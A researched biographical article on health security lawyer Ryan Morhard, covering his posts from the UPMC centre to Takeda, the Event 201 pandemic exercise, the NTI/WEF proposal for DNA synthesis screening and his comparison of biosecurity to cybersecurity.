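# The career of Ryan Morhard in health security and biosecurity policy

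## Legal training, first posts and the dates of his career

Ryan Morhard is an American lawyer by training who works on policy for epidemics and biological risks. He has worked for a health security research centre in Baltimore, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the World Economic Forum, the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and the drug maker Takeda Pharmaceuticals. His main public argument is that a growing biotechnology industry needs biosecurity much as computing needs cybersecurity.

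Health security means protecting populations from epidemics and other large health emergencies, whatever their cause, such as a new strain of influenza or an anthrax attack. Biosecurity is narrower and covers measures against the theft, misuse or deliberate release of biological agents. Morhard also uses the term more loosely, for defence against biological threats in general.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the main treaty in this field, requires its members to destroy any biological weapons they hold and forbids them to develop, produce or stockpile more. It opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. *Biological Weapons Convention Meeting of Experts to Convene in Geneva* (United Nations Office at Geneva, 2015) describes it as the first multilateral disarmament treaty to ban a whole category of weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit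 that works on nuclear and biological dangers, counts 190 ratifications. The treaty has no inspectorate or other system for verifying that members comply.

### Degrees and dates

Morhard studied neuroscience at the University of Pittsburgh and law at Washington University in St. Louis. Coursera's instructor profile, *Ryan Morhard*, lists the degrees as a BS and a JD. His biographies give no year for either.

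The biographies also give almost no years for his jobs, only their order. The fullest is the Georgetown Center for Global Health Science and Security's *Ryan Morhard, J.D*, which lists the Baltimore centre, HHS, the Forum and Ginkgo, in that order. The same sequence appears in *Ryan Morhard* from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank that put him on its biotechnology task force. Lawfare's *Ryan Morhard*, a short contributor's note on a national security law site, is consistent with it.

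The CNAS, Lawfare and Georgetown pages still place him at Ginkgo because they are old. The Atlantic Council's *Ryan Morhard* and the World Economic Forum's *Ryan Morhard* both list him at Takeda, with Ginkgo as his previous employer. The Atlantic Council page can be dated because it lists him as a Millennium Fellow for 2025–2026. It gives his Takeda title as global public policy lead, while the Forum page gives it as director for international policy. He may have changed jobs, or these may be two descriptions of the same one. His Ginkgo title also varies, from "Director" at CNAS and Lawfare to "Senior Director" at Georgetown, most likely because he was promoted.

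The sources also conflict on the name of the Baltimore centre. Georgetown calls it the Johns Hopkins University Center for Health Security, but the UPMC Center for Health Security's *Annual Report 2012-2013* and *Annual Report 2013-2014* both list Morhard as an associate. The centre began at Johns Hopkins in 1998. In 2003 it joined UPMC, a non-profit hospital system and insurer based in Pittsburgh, and it later returned to Johns Hopkins. Georgetown is therefore using the centre's present name for a period when it belonged to UPMC. Every dated document that places Morhard there comes from the UPMC years.

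No start or end dates have been found for Morhard's time at HHS or Ginkgo, so those in the table are inferred from the posts before and after. He worked on the Zika response at HHS, which puts him there in about 2016, as the virus spread through the Americas in 2015 and 2016. At the Forum he dealt with COVAX, the international scheme for sharing Covid-19 vaccines. COVAX began in April 2020, so he was at the Forum then or later.

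| Employer | Title | Earliest dated evidence | Latest dated evidence | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UPMC Center for Health Security (until 2013, Center for Biosecurity of UPMC) | Associate | December 2012, a journal article (post at that date inferred); title confirmed March 2013 | Late May 2014 (inferred from the last events in an annual report) | UPMC Center for Health Security, 2012–2013 report; UPMC Center for Health Security, 2013–2014 report |
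| HHS | Branch Chief for International Partnerships | None; after May 2014 (inferred) | None; there in about 2016, gone by July 2019 (both inferred) | Georgetown Center for Global Health Science and Security; CNAS |
| World Economic Forum | Project lead; led work on pandemics and other biological risks | July 2019 | 2020, after April (month inferred) | CNAS, for the role and 2020 |
| Ginkgo Bioworks | Director, then Senior Director, for Policy and Partnerships (order inferred) | None; 2020 or later (inferred) | None; gone by the 2025–2026 fellowship (inferred) | CNAS; Lawfare; Georgetown Center for Global Health Science and Security |
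| Takeda Pharmaceuticals | Global Public Policy Lead, or Director, International Policy | 2025–2026 fellowship | 2025–2026 fellowship | Atlantic Council; World Economic Forum |

Alongside these jobs, Morhard has been an affiliate of Georgetown's Center for Global Health Science and Security, according to the Georgetown, CNAS and Lawfare pages. The two pages from his time at Takeda omit this and instead list an adjunct professorship at Georgetown's School of Foreign Service and an affiliation with Northeastern University's Center for International Affairs and World Cultures. All five pages list him as a term member of the Council on Foreign Relations. His published biographies list no post at NTI.

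### The Baltimore centre

When Morhard first appears in its records, the centre was expanding its work beyond biological attacks. Its director, the physician Tom Inglesby, said it changed its name in 2013 because the staff now also worked on pandemics, natural disasters, contaminated food and nuclear accidents. Much of its work was studies for federal bodies, including the Department of Homeland Security and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's office for countering weapons of mass destruction. The centre also edited a journal, *Biosecurity and Bioterrorism*, and ran a fellowship for people starting out in the field. Most of the researchers came from medicine, public health or the sciences. Morhard and the deputy director, Anita Cicero, were the only people on the 2012–2013 staff list with law degrees.

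His earliest documented publication is a legal article on who would pay the victims of an American nuclear disaster, published in late 2012 with Sanjana Ravi, an analyst at the UPMC Center for Health Security. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, nuclear utilities jointly provide liability cover, which then stood at up to $12.6 billion. By an estimate the centre cites, payments to victims of the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan would reach $143 billion, more than eleven times as much. Japanese costs are only a rough guide to American ones, but the gap is so wide that the exact figure matters little. Morhard and Ravi concluded that Congress and the industry should agree in advance on how to cover costs beyond the fund, on terms fair to victims and feasible for the plants. They also recommended putting more effort into emergency planning, since a better response leaves fewer losses to compensate.

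His other work there was collaborative, mostly on how hospitals and health departments cope in a disaster. He co-wrote a paper on how New York's hospitals absorbed patients during Hurricane Sandy in October 2012, when the storm forced more than 6,000 patients out of hospitals, nursing homes and care facilities in and around the city. With five others, he also wrote a survey of the Medical Reserve Corps, which the government created after medical volunteers rushed to the World Trade Center site in September 2001 and nobody could check their credentials. The centre's research found that the corps's units, by then more than 900, were becoming more important in disasters, especially in evacuation shelters and at medicine distribution points.

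A third project, an August 2013 report on bedside tests for infectious disease, dealt more with the economics of biosecurity. Manufacturers had good commercial reasons to develop tests for chronic illness but weak ones to develop tests for infections. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency wanted to know whether industry-wide standards might change that. The team described the strengths and weaknesses of possible standards and suggested ways to overcome the market obstacles.

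### *When Good Food Goes Bad*

His best-documented project at the centre is *When Good Food Goes Bad* (Nuzzo, Wollner and colleagues, 2013), which examines how well American authorities detect and stop food poisoning outbreaks that cross state lines. Jennifer Nuzzo, a senior associate, was the lead author. Morhard is listed third of six authors, with no indication of which parts he wrote.

Food belongs in a biosecurity centre's work because the health department staff who investigate ordinary salmonella would probably also be the first to notice if someone deliberately contaminated the food supply. They would use the same laboratories, so the country's defence against an attack depends partly on how well they do their everyday work.

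The team reviewed the published literature, government policies and reports on major outbreaks of the previous decade. It then spoke with more than 40 experts from 25 organisations, including the White House, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), state and local health departments and private companies. The experts spoke on a not-for-attribution basis. The team did not seek consensus, and the recommendations are its own. The study therefore reports practitioners' informed opinions about what was going wrong, but it did not test whether the proposed remedies would shorten an outbreak.

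Foodborne illness affected more than 40 million Americans each year, put 128,000 in hospital, killed 3,000 and cost more than $77 billion. (The report gives inconsistent figures for an outbreak from contaminated cantaloupe, with 146 ill and 30 dead in its summary but 147 and 33 in its introduction.) Most foodborne illnesses are never recognised as part of an outbreak. When an outbreak is detected, the hardest step is finding the food responsible, because investigators rely on patients' patchy accounts of what they ate around the time of infection, and a single ingredient may have passed through a long chain of suppliers. States also differed widely in how fast they acted. The best interviewed every patient with a relevant infection, paid couriers to take specimens to public laboratories and identified strains on schedule.

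One finding was that clinics could unintentionally disable a national warning system by adopting better diagnostic tests. PulseNet, a CDC surveillance programme, compares strains of bacteria from patients in different places; a match suggests a common source. The comparison requires an isolate, meaning bacteria grown from a patient's specimen. Clinics were switching to tests that skip the growing step, which still give the doctor a diagnosis but leave the public laboratory with nothing to compare. "Without clinical isolates, PulseNet will not function," Nuzzo and colleagues wrote.

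The team first recommended that the government pay for new tests that give a fast diagnosis and still let investigators link cases. They also wanted Congress to restore health department funding to at least its 2005 level, and thought that even less than $1 million extra per state could make a substantial difference. They recommended that federal agencies connect their separate databases, starting with PulseNet and VetNet, the Department of Agriculture's counterpart for animals. They also wanted Congress to fully fund the Food Safety Modernization Act, a law aimed mainly at preventing contamination, although they expected it to do little for the response once people were ill.

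The remaining recommendation called for a response network that would give state and local investigators direct access to food companies' expertise and data. Most investigators reached industry through federal agencies and often got too little information to act on. Of the five recommendations, this one has the most in common with Morhard's later work, which centered on joint planning between governments and companies. Because there were six authors, the recommendation cannot be credited to him.

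The trade press covered the report within days. Food Safety News' *Foodborne Illness Outbreaks Need More Aggressive Response* (2013) compared the response the centre wanted to that of the *Taney*, a ship that immediately turned its guns on the attackers at Pearl Harbor. The FDA's *Foodborne Outbreak Response Improvement Plan* later aimed to make investigations faster and better coordinated. The report had much the same aim, but that is weak evidence that it influenced the plan.

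### Law before the epidemic

Morhard returned to legal questions in 2014, this time on epidemics. In February of that year, 27 countries and three international organisations launched the Global Health Security Agenda, a joint effort to help states prevent, detect and respond to public health emergencies. In *Legal and regulatory capacity to support the global health security agenda*, Morhard and Katz (2014) argued that the effort depends on what they call legal preparedness, which means having the necessary national and international laws and regulations in place before an emergency. A health ministry with a good laboratory, for example, still needs the authority to demand case reports, and a country can't use a donated vaccine if its rules block its import.

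The article came out in a special issue of the centre's journal, and the UPMC Center for Health Security's *Annual Report 2014-2015* lists the issue's full contents. No dated evidence places him at the centre that late, so the article may date from the end of that job or the start of the next. Others later took up the subject. The Global Health Security Agenda's *Legal Preparedness Action Package* now brings countries and experts together to develop tools for this purpose, and *Advancing Legal Preparedness through the Global Health Security Agenda*, from 2022, cites Morhard and Katz among its sources. The citation shows that specialists still knew of the article eight years later, but not that the programme grew out of it.

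### The health department and the BWC delegation

Morhard then joined HHS, the parent department of the CDC and the FDA, as Branch Chief for International Partnerships. His biographies do not name the office that housed the branch, so it is hard to tell exactly what the branch ran. The department's work with other governments, as listed on its preparedness website, included a North American plan for animal and pandemic influenza, a partnership against biological threats in the Southern Caucasus, and a trilateral forum on outbreak response and bioterrorism investigation. It is unknown whether Morhard's branch handled any of these.

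Ebola spread through Guinea, Sierra Leone and Liberia from 2014. By the middle of 2015, the UPMC Center for Health Security put the toll at more than 26,000 reported cases and more than 11,000 deaths. Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe birth defects, followed in the Americas. Georgetown and CNAS say Morhard led "engagement in multilateral, regional, and bilateral partnerships" in response to both. Their pages use almost the same sentence, so they probably draw on one text and count as one source. The Atlantic Council describes him as "coordinating" partnerships, which is a more modest claim. The public records found so far do not name him in connection with any agreement, shipment or decision from either response.

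Coursera's profile is the only biography that dates from his time in the department, but it gives no year. It lists among his fields of expertise the national security implications of emerging science and technology, the subject of much of his later writing.

He also served on the US delegation to the BWC. Health departments have a role there because the treaty's members also discuss how to help a country that suffers a biological attack, and that help would look much like the response to a natural epidemic. The U.S. Department of Health and Human Services described its part as a commitment to helping countries build public health systems that can counter biological threats. In August 2014 the United States submitted a paper proposing an agenda for international assistance in preparing for and responding to biological incidents, though nothing links Morhard to it. UNODA, the UN's disarmament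 office, keeps the paper on file.

His biographies do not give his role or the year he served. A United Nations list of participants in the treaty's preparatory meetings of April and August 2016 names 17 people for the United States, most of them from the State and Defense Departments. The list includes Rebecca Katz, his 2014 co-author, as a public health consultant to the State Department, but it does not include Morhard, so he must have served at another meeting.

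## Work on epidemics at the World Economic Forum

After HHS, Morhard moved to the World Economic Forum, a not-for-profit foundation best known for its annual meeting in Davos. Klaus Schwab created it so that business leaders could meet and work with other groups, according to its *Leadership and Governance*. The Forum can bring together ministers, chief executives and heads of international bodies, which O'Halloran (2020), in *Role of international collaboration to address the challenges of COVID-19*, called "multistakeholder cooperation". The participants decide whether to act afterwards, since the Forum has no authority to order a government to open a border or a company to release its stock of masks.

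Morhard was at the World Economic Forum by October 2017, when the Virginia Gazette (2017) quoted him as the Forum's project lead for global health security. He had therefore left HHS by then. The next record of him at the Forum is from July 2019. The Gazette article covered a simulated outbreak that the Forum had helped the World Bank organise for ministers from about a dozen countries.

Asked about his role in an interview with the aid news site Devex, Morhard named three organisations that he said the Forum had incubated and launched (Cornish, 2019). Gavi helps poorer countries pay for vaccines. The Global Fund finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), set up in 2017, coordinates and finances the development of vaccines against epidemic diseases. They show what a meeting can start, but governments and foundations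 supply most of the money, and the launches would have achieved little without it.

### The business case

In January 2019 the Forum and the Harvard Global Health Institute released *Outbreak Readiness and Business Impact* (Sands and colleagues, 2019), a paper on why companies should care about epidemics. Its lead author, Peter Sands, also headed the Global Fund. Neither the abstract nor the press release mentions Morhard, so there is no basis for crediting him with the paper, but it contains much of the reasoning he used in public that year.

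Sands and colleagues thought that global loss estimates made the problem look too large for any one company to act on. They proposed estimating each company's exposure from the locations of its staff, suppliers and customers, and the team built a prototype dashboard to do this. The World Economic Forum's *Business action agenda* advised companies to write remote working policies, plan for the loss of public transport and childcare, and check on their suppliers and their suppliers' suppliers. Most large companies were rushing to take these steps a year later.

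The World Economic Forum (2019) told companies that pandemics would cause average economic losses of $570 billion a year, or 0.7% of world output. An earlier estimate for influenza pandemics was about $60 billion. The higher figure came from the economists Fan, Jamison and Summers, who also put a monetary value on the years of life lost. Economists normally do this, but a company that read the figure as a forecast of lost sales would be badly misled.

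Another figure in the same release is more relevant to Morhard's argument. The World Bank attributed only 39% of the economic losses to effects on infected people, and most of the rest to healthy people changing their behaviour to avoid infection. If that is right, much of the damage depends on people's decisions, and better decisions could reduce it.

### The Devex interview

Morhard applied this reasoning to air travel. He described a race to the bottom in which one airline cancels its flights when an outbreak begins and others follow "out of an abundance of caution". He didn't explain why the others follow, but the incentives are easy to infer. An airline that keeps flying alone gets the blame if a passenger brings the disease home, while one that cancels along with its rivals loses some revenue but avoids criticism. Governments face much the same choice over travel advisories and border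 closures.

Morhard proposed better information and closer relationships between the people deciding on cancellations. He argued that a cancellation will usually not happen if it does nothing against the epidemic and brings no political or financial reward. If airlines, ministries and health agencies shared what they knew, expectations would shift and people would become less tolerant of pointless cancellations.

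Good data alone may not prevent border closures, because a frightened public can reward officials for them. Morhard told the Virginia Gazette in 2017 that countries dependent on tourism come under pressure to take steps that may backfire, and that closing a border may look like aggressive action.

He also wanted health officials to use data from outside medicine, such as mobile-phone records, web searches, social media and geospatial data. He gave no worked example, but the usual idea is that phone records show how many people travel from an affected town to other places, which helps forecasters judge where cases will appear next, while a rise in searches for certain symptoms may come before the first clinic reports. Morhard complained that such projects were one-offs. Officials who first hear of a forecasting tool in the middle of an epidemic have no time to learn what it can do, so they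 need to be introduced to it and trained beforehand.

Morhard said that with about 200 epidemic events a year, health agencies and companies should be in contact all year round. But he also said that governments and companies should not cooperate on things either could do alone, and that each side needs its own motive for taking part. He compared a good epidemic response to a fire brigade that tries to put out the fire without wrecking the house.

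### Event 201

Three months later Morhard helped run a pandemic exercise in New York. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Event 201* lists him as the Forum's exercise lead. The Forum hosted the exercise with the Johns Hopkins centre, where Morhard had previously worked, and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. The Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker, provided funding. Eric Toner of the Johns Hopkins centre led the overall exercise team.

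The exercise took place on 18 October 2019 and lasted three and a half hours. Fifteen players, including the head of China's disease control agency, a former deputy director of the CIA, and managers from Lufthansa and Marriott, sat as a "Pandemic Emergency Board" before an invited audience of nearly 130. The players watched mock news broadcasts, heard staff briefings and debated how to respond to a contagious and lethal coronavirus called CAPS. According to the Diplomatic Courier's *A Global Health Crisis in Four Parts*, the discussion covered four subjects: medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and tests), trade and travel, the economic fallout, and communications. In the organisers' script, reproduced in RallyPoint's *The Event 201 scenario*, the virus eventually becomes a childhood disease that never completely disappears.

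In a statement for the exercise, quoted in ContagionLive's *Johns Hopkins Initiative Hopes to Better Prepare for Pandemics*, Morhard said that outbreaks are inevitable "but the economic damage they cause is not". The line comes almost word for word from the abstract by Sands and colleagues.

The three hosts published seven joint recommendations in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Public-Private Cooperation for Pandemic Preparedness and Response* (2020), which lists no individual names. They wanted governments to sign agreements in advance with logistics, distribution and social media companies, and to pay for more capacity to make vaccines, drugs and tests quickly. They proposed a larger international stockpile, partly "virtual", with manufacturers contracted to supply the World Health Organization (WHO) on request. They also said that countries and transport companies should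 keep travel and trade going even in a severe pandemic, that business leaders should lobby for preparedness, and that development banks should make emergency money easier to use. Finally, they asked media companies to prioritize official messages and suppress false ones.

Børge Brende, the Forum's president, and Morhard wrote about the exercise in March 2020 in *A New York simulation showed we weren't prepared for coronavirus* (2020), published by the World Economic Forum. They don't name Event 201, and they count sixteen leaders instead of fifteen. It is almost certainly the same event, because the author note in a South African reprint describes a workshop the Forum co-convened in New York in late 2019 on a hypothetical new coronavirus.

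They wrote that the simulation had shown the world to be unprepared. The world was unprepared, but an exercise of this kind could hardly have shown it. The organisers wrote the scenario to draw attention to gaps they already knew about, and they said the exercise was meant to educate leaders, not to test any organisation's procedures. The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2019* (2019) had already provided stronger evidence, reporting that most countries had not yet met the minimum standards for detecting and responding to outbreaks in international rules that took effect in 2007.

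### Border closures and Covid-19

The March 2020 article listed closing borders among "risk-averse, and often unsubstantiated, decisions", along with hoarding masks and stigmatising Asian people. Within weeks, much of the world had closed its borders, which severely tested the article's argument about travel.

The World Economic Forum (2018) based its case on earlier outbreaks. It pointed out that bans on flights from countries with H1N1 influenza had failed to contain the virus in 2009, and that airport screening had not worked against either H1N1 or SARS. H1N1 had cost Mexican tourism an estimated $5 billion. During the Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016, WHO advised against general travel restrictions but still recorded 41 of them. This is fair evidence that bans often fail but poor evidence of what they cost, since the tourism losses also include people who stayed at home out of fear and would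 have done so even if flights had continued.

Covid-19 produced at least one clear counterexample. New Zealand shut its border to almost all foreigners in March 2020, quarantined returning residents, and had fewer than 100 deaths from the disease by the end of 2021. A strict lockdown at home also helped, and a remote island country can close its border more completely than most. But the lockdown could hardly have kept the virus out for so long if infected travellers had kept arriving. In countries where the virus was already spreading widely, a few more cases from abroad made much less difference.

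In 2017, Morhard doubted border closures because they wouldn't necessarily work against a disease that spreads without symptoms. Temperature checks at airports miss infected travellers who feel well, and a government may close the border after such a disease has already come in. But a closure or compulsory quarantine also stops the travellers that screening misses. His argument therefore holds for late or partial restrictions but was wrong as a general rule, which the Event 201 recommendation comes close to making it.

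### Covid-19 partnerships and the leaders' programme

Far less is on record about what Morhard did once the pandemic had begun. An older World Economic Forum biography describes him as "engaging with" bodies including the G7, the G20, Africa CDC (the African Union's public health agency), the ACT-Accelerator and COVAX. The ACT-Accelerator was an international effort to develop Covid-19 tests, treatments and vaccines and share them between countries, and COVAX was its vaccine arm. Gavi and CEPI, which both had old connections to the Forum, helped to run COVAX. "Engaging" could mean anything from negotiating to attending calls, and no document found so far ties him to a particular decision. GARP's *The World Economic Forum on Pandemic Alert* mentions that the Forum announced a COVID Action Platform in March 2020 with WHO's support, but Morhard's role in it, if any, is unknown.

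By January 2020 his title also covered international organisations and "IGWELs" (Informal Gatherings of World Economic Leaders). The World Economic Forum's *Carl Björkman* identifies Björkman, another member of staff, as head of that programme, so Morhard probably led part of it. His biography mentions arranging "high-level geopolitical deliberations", which is consistent with this role, but their subjects and participants are unknown.

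### Screening orders for DNA

Morhard's best-documented biosecurity work at the Forum is *Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction* (2020), a joint report with NTI on made-to-order DNA. The report lists four contributors, and Morhard is the only one from the Forum.

Laboratories routinely send a DNA sequence to a company and get the physical DNA back. This is a risk because a virus's genome is also a sequence. In 2006, journalists from *The Guardian* ordered a piece of smallpox DNA to a residential address. According to the Institute for Progress' *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, this may have pushed governments and industry towards screening. In 2018, Canadian researchers showed that $100,000 was enough to make horsepox, a close relative of smallpox.

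DNA synthesis screening works in two stages. Software first compares a customer's order with known sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. If nothing matches, the company makes the DNA. If something does, an employee checks what the sequence is and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it, for example in a laboratory with permission to work on the organism. In 2020 no government required any of this. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, did it voluntarily, and little was known about what other companies did.

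Voluntary screening was also becoming harder to afford because the price of DNA kept falling while the cost of screening it did not. Screening took a growing share of the profit on each order, and a company that skipped it could charge less than its competitors. Benchtop machines could also allow laboratories to make their own DNA without ordering from a company.

The working group wanted to make screening so cheap and easy that no company would have a reason to avoid it. A new technical consortium would start in early 2020, agree on a list of dangerous sequences, write the matching software, and supply both to every DNA provider and benchtop manufacturer by 2021. Benchtop machines might block the synthesis of anything on the list. An international body, new or existing, would oversee the work.

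The group acknowledged that screening was unlikely to stop a state or other well-resourced, highly trained actors, and that very short pieces of DNA were difficult to check. The list could also help an attacker by showing which sequences matter most, so the group suggested encrypting it and using only published sequences. An opinion piece in the journal *Health Security* was titled *NTI/WEF White Paper on DNA Synthesis Advances the Discussion but Misses the Mark* (2020).

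The institutions were set up later than planned. By the time NTI and the Forum held the consortium's third annual meeting in May 2022, every provider was supposed to have the tool. NTI then set up a separate organisation, IBBIS, under Piers Millett, a member of the 2020 working group. When Yassif described better screening worldwide as IBBIS's first job, in *Jaime Yassif on the need for better safeguarding of bioscience*, that work was still to be done. Benchtop machines had meanwhile arrived, and by December 2024 a device the size of a minifridge could make short strands of DNA, according to the Institute for Progress' *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024).

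The legal gap had narrowed but not closed. On its programme page, NTI credits the US government with a workable screening system for federally funded science and calls on Congress to cover everyone else. The page must date from March 2026 or later, because it lists a vice president who rejoined that month. Six years on, the proposal had led to a consortium and a permanent organisation, but not to the universal screening it was meant to achieve.

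In the preface, Arnaud Bernaert, the Forum's head of health, wrote that the internet "was built without cybersecurity in mind". The same parallel had already appeared, without a named author, in the Forum's 2019 risk report. Morhard later made it central to his argument for industry's role in biosecurity.

### Influence and accountability

Critics of public-private health governance object that it gives companies a say in public decisions without making them answer for the results, since voters don't elect working groups and can't remove them as they can a minister.

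The Forum's projects lend this objection some support. The 27 members of the DNA working group included senior people from companies that sell synthetic DNA, among them Twist Bioscience and Thermo Fisher, and two from Ginkgo, which later hired Morhard. Members took part in a personal capacity, but the options the group offered governments included paying companies to adopt screening and limiting the legal liability of those that used the common tool. The Event 201 hosts also suggested subsidies for critical trade routes and possible liability protection. There may be good reasons for all of these measures, but companies would benefit from them and helped to draft some.

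In the Devex interview, Morhard answered that very little can be done about epidemics without both sides. Companies own the aircraft, the vaccine factories and the DNA machines, so a plan made without the companies may be impossible to carry out. The Forum's proposals also have no force until someone adopts them. The DNA group itself listed legislation among the options and asked for a consortium with open membership and procedures.

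This is a good reason to involve companies. It is less help in deciding who is responsible when a voluntary scheme falls short, as the DNA timetable did, or who protects the public when a company's data becomes part of a health programme. When Cornish asked Morhard directly whether private partnerships around health data were a concern, Morhard talked about the opportunities.

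## Industry policy work and the comparison with cybersecurity

By November 2020 Morhard had left the Forum for Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company that engineers cells for other businesses. A perfume maker that wants yeast to produce a scent, for example, can pay Ginkgo to design the DNA, put it into the yeast and find the version that performs best. Ginkgo Bioworks (2021) listed food, fragrance and pharmaceuticals among its markets.

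Covid-19 led Ginkgo Bioworks to start a second business, a unit called Concentric that ran monitoring tests in schools. Monitoring means testing a whole group, most of them healthy, to catch infections before they spread, rather than to diagnose individual patients. In the company's *DNA Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, management credited this work with helping to open 5,000 American schools.

The unit later expanded into tracking dangerous organisms more widely, and in April 2024 it was renamed Ginkgo Biosecurity (2024). It reports sampling flights that began in 126 countries at 11 airports, four of them outside the United States. It also reports more than 15.3 million samples but only about 97,000 sequenced samples, and sequencing is the step that identifies a new variant. These are the company's own figures, and they measure how much it collected, not how often it gave a useful warning.

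Morhard's policy job covered how biotechnology affects "sustainability, health, security, and competitiveness", according to the Georgetown Center for Global Health Science and Security. When Ginkgo hired the epidemic forecaster Dylan George in April 2021, it also listed Morhard among the principals of its biosecurity team, alongside a retired army general and a former manager at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. His name does not appear on any contract or testing programme on the public record.

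The earliest dated record of him at Ginkgo is a seminar at Georgetown on 13 November 2020. Georgetown Global Health Institute's *The Role of the Bioeconomy in Ending this Pandemic* (2020) describes him as working on Concentric. He told the audience that a strong bioeconomy, the part of the economy that makes things with biology, would offer much better ways to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. He was making this argument, his main one, within months of leaving the Forum. The date he joined the CNAS task force and what he contributed to it are unknown.

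### Two articles from 2022

Morhard almost certainly wrote an article on Think Global Health, a website of the Council on Foreign Relations. The writer recalls running pandemic "war games" before Covid-19, several sentences appear nearly word for word in a later essay under Morhard's name, and the site has an author page for him. The article's vaccine count and mention of the omicron variant date it to early 2022.

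The article describes two hypothetical cases, the same coronavirus arriving in 2009 and a new one arriving in 2029. In 2009, no mRNA vaccines would have been ready for mass production, and reading DNA cost about 100 times as much as it did in 2019. Morhard hoped that by 2029, "evergreen" factories in rich and poor countries would make vaccines during pandemics and everyday biological products the rest of the time.

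Morhard (2022) wrote *Programmable Biology Puts Biotech on the Geopolitical Agenda* for the national security readers of Lawfare, which published it on 21 November. The article is mostly about manufacturing and competition with China. He compared DNA to computer code and a redesigned cell to a phone running a new app. He argued that drug companies adopted biotechnology first because they had the research budgets for it, not because biology is better suited to making medicines than other products. Now that costs have fallen, a company can rent a biotechnology platform as it rents computing power from Amazon Web Services.

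He asked the federal government to carry out President Biden's executive order on biotechnology in full and produce the national genomic sequencing strategy that Congress had required in the CHIPS and Science Act. He also wanted it to make good use of a new National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology and invest in biosecurity. ChinaTalk's *Biotech 101* identifies the commission's chair as Jason Kelly, Ginkgo's co-founder and chief executive. Morhard did not mention Kelly, and it is unclear whether Kelly was already chair.

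### The DNA age

The fullest version of the argument is Morhard's *Global Health Security in the DNA Age*, an undated essay for the Council on Foreign Relations. It probably appeared in the last weeks of 2022, because Morhard treats the National Biodefense Strategy of October 2022 as recent and expects the biotechnology commission to start meeting soon.

Morhard's argument starts from the costs of reading, writing and editing DNA, which are falling faster than the cost of computing did under Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper and more powerful chips. Industries that never used biotechnology can therefore begin to use it. He expected that by the end of the decade these might include manufacturing industries that account for more than a third of world output, or just under $30 trillion.

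The $30 trillion is the size of the industries, not the amount biology would add to them. In Lawfare he had blurred this difference by writing that synthetic biology itself could "account for" that sum. A better guide to biology's contribution is the McKinsey Global Institute's estimate of $2 trillion to $4 trillion a year in direct economic impact within ten to twenty years. The Think Global Health article gives the whole range, while the essay gives only $4 trillion, as a potential figure.

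He then argues that governments can turn this industrial capacity against epidemics. His evidence is a comparison between Covid-19 and the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009–2010:

| | H1N1 | Covid-19, to late 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccine doses given worldwide | More than 350 million | More than 12.8 billion |
| Virus samples sequenced | Fewer than 10,000, in the United States | More than 13 million sequences shared, worldwide |

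Morhard concedes that it is "not entirely fair" to compare the two responses directly. The vaccine figures differ by a factor of about 37, but H1N1 was much milder than Covid-19, and WHO declared it over after 14 months. At the time of the comparison, Covid-19 had lasted almost three years, and many people had received three or four doses. The sequencing figures are even less comparable, because one is an American count and the other is global. American laboratories alone had shared millions of coronavirus sequences by then, so the increase would still be enormous in a proper comparison, but smaller than the 1,300-fold difference between the raw numbers.

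Morhard attributes the increase in capacity to the bioeconomy by elimination, arguing that governments neglected preparedness between the two pandemics. This is fairly convincing for sequencing, since the price fell long before anyone needed coronavirus genomes. It is weaker for vaccines, because governments had paid for much of the underlying research and in 2020 spent billions of dollars on trials, factories and advance orders. Morhard acknowledges that the bioeconomy needs "public sector leadership and support", but his comparison doesn't separate the bioeconomy's contribution from the public sector's.

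He also calls the new capacity "neglect-resistant". A plant that makes only pandemic vaccines has no customers between pandemics, whereas one that also makes food ingredients can stay open. This is probably his best economic point. But a food plant can't simply switch to injectable vaccines, which need different equipment and a regulator's approval, so somebody would still have to pay to keep it ready to make them.

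If capacity grows as he expects, future responses need not face shortages, and access to tests and vaccines will be "primarily a political decision". The biodefence strategy set targets of a test for a new pathogen within 12 hours and enough vaccine for the whole country within 130 days. He considered these targets practical but offered no timetable or trial to support that judgement.

### The risks and the treaty

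The same tools create new dangers. Morhard lists experiments that make pathogens spread more easily or cause worse disease, the misuse of synthetic DNA, and the growing number of laboratories that handle the most dangerous organisms. He welcomed the creation of IBBIS but did not mention that it grew out of his own project at the Forum.

He thought the BWC was badly equipped to deal with these dangers. It had only a few staff and, by his account, a smaller budget than an average McDonald's franchise. Members are supposed to file yearly reports, called confidence-building measures, so that others can judge whether they are complying, but he wrote that most did not do so in 2021. He considered the kind of verification used for nuclear or chemical weapons impractical because so much biotechnology is dual-use, meaning that the same equipment can be used for good or harm.

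The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley still wants on-site inspections. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (2026), she argues that inspections disrupt secret programmes even when they catch nobody. The prospect of a visit or a police raid led programmes in Iraq and the Soviet Union, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, to stop work for a time, move equipment or destroy material. Morhard's objection doesn't refute this argument. Inspectors can make cheating slower and riskier even if dual use makes it hard for them to certify that a country is innocent. International inspectors visit chemical plants, which are often dual-use too.

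### What biosecurity would borrow

Morhard concludes that biosecurity should grow with the biotechnology industry, as cybersecurity grew with computing. Managing biological risk had mostly meant preparing public health agencies for outbreaks. In a large bioeconomy, companies would also have products and customers to protect, so they would pay for protection and develop better tools. He takes three practices from cybersecurity.

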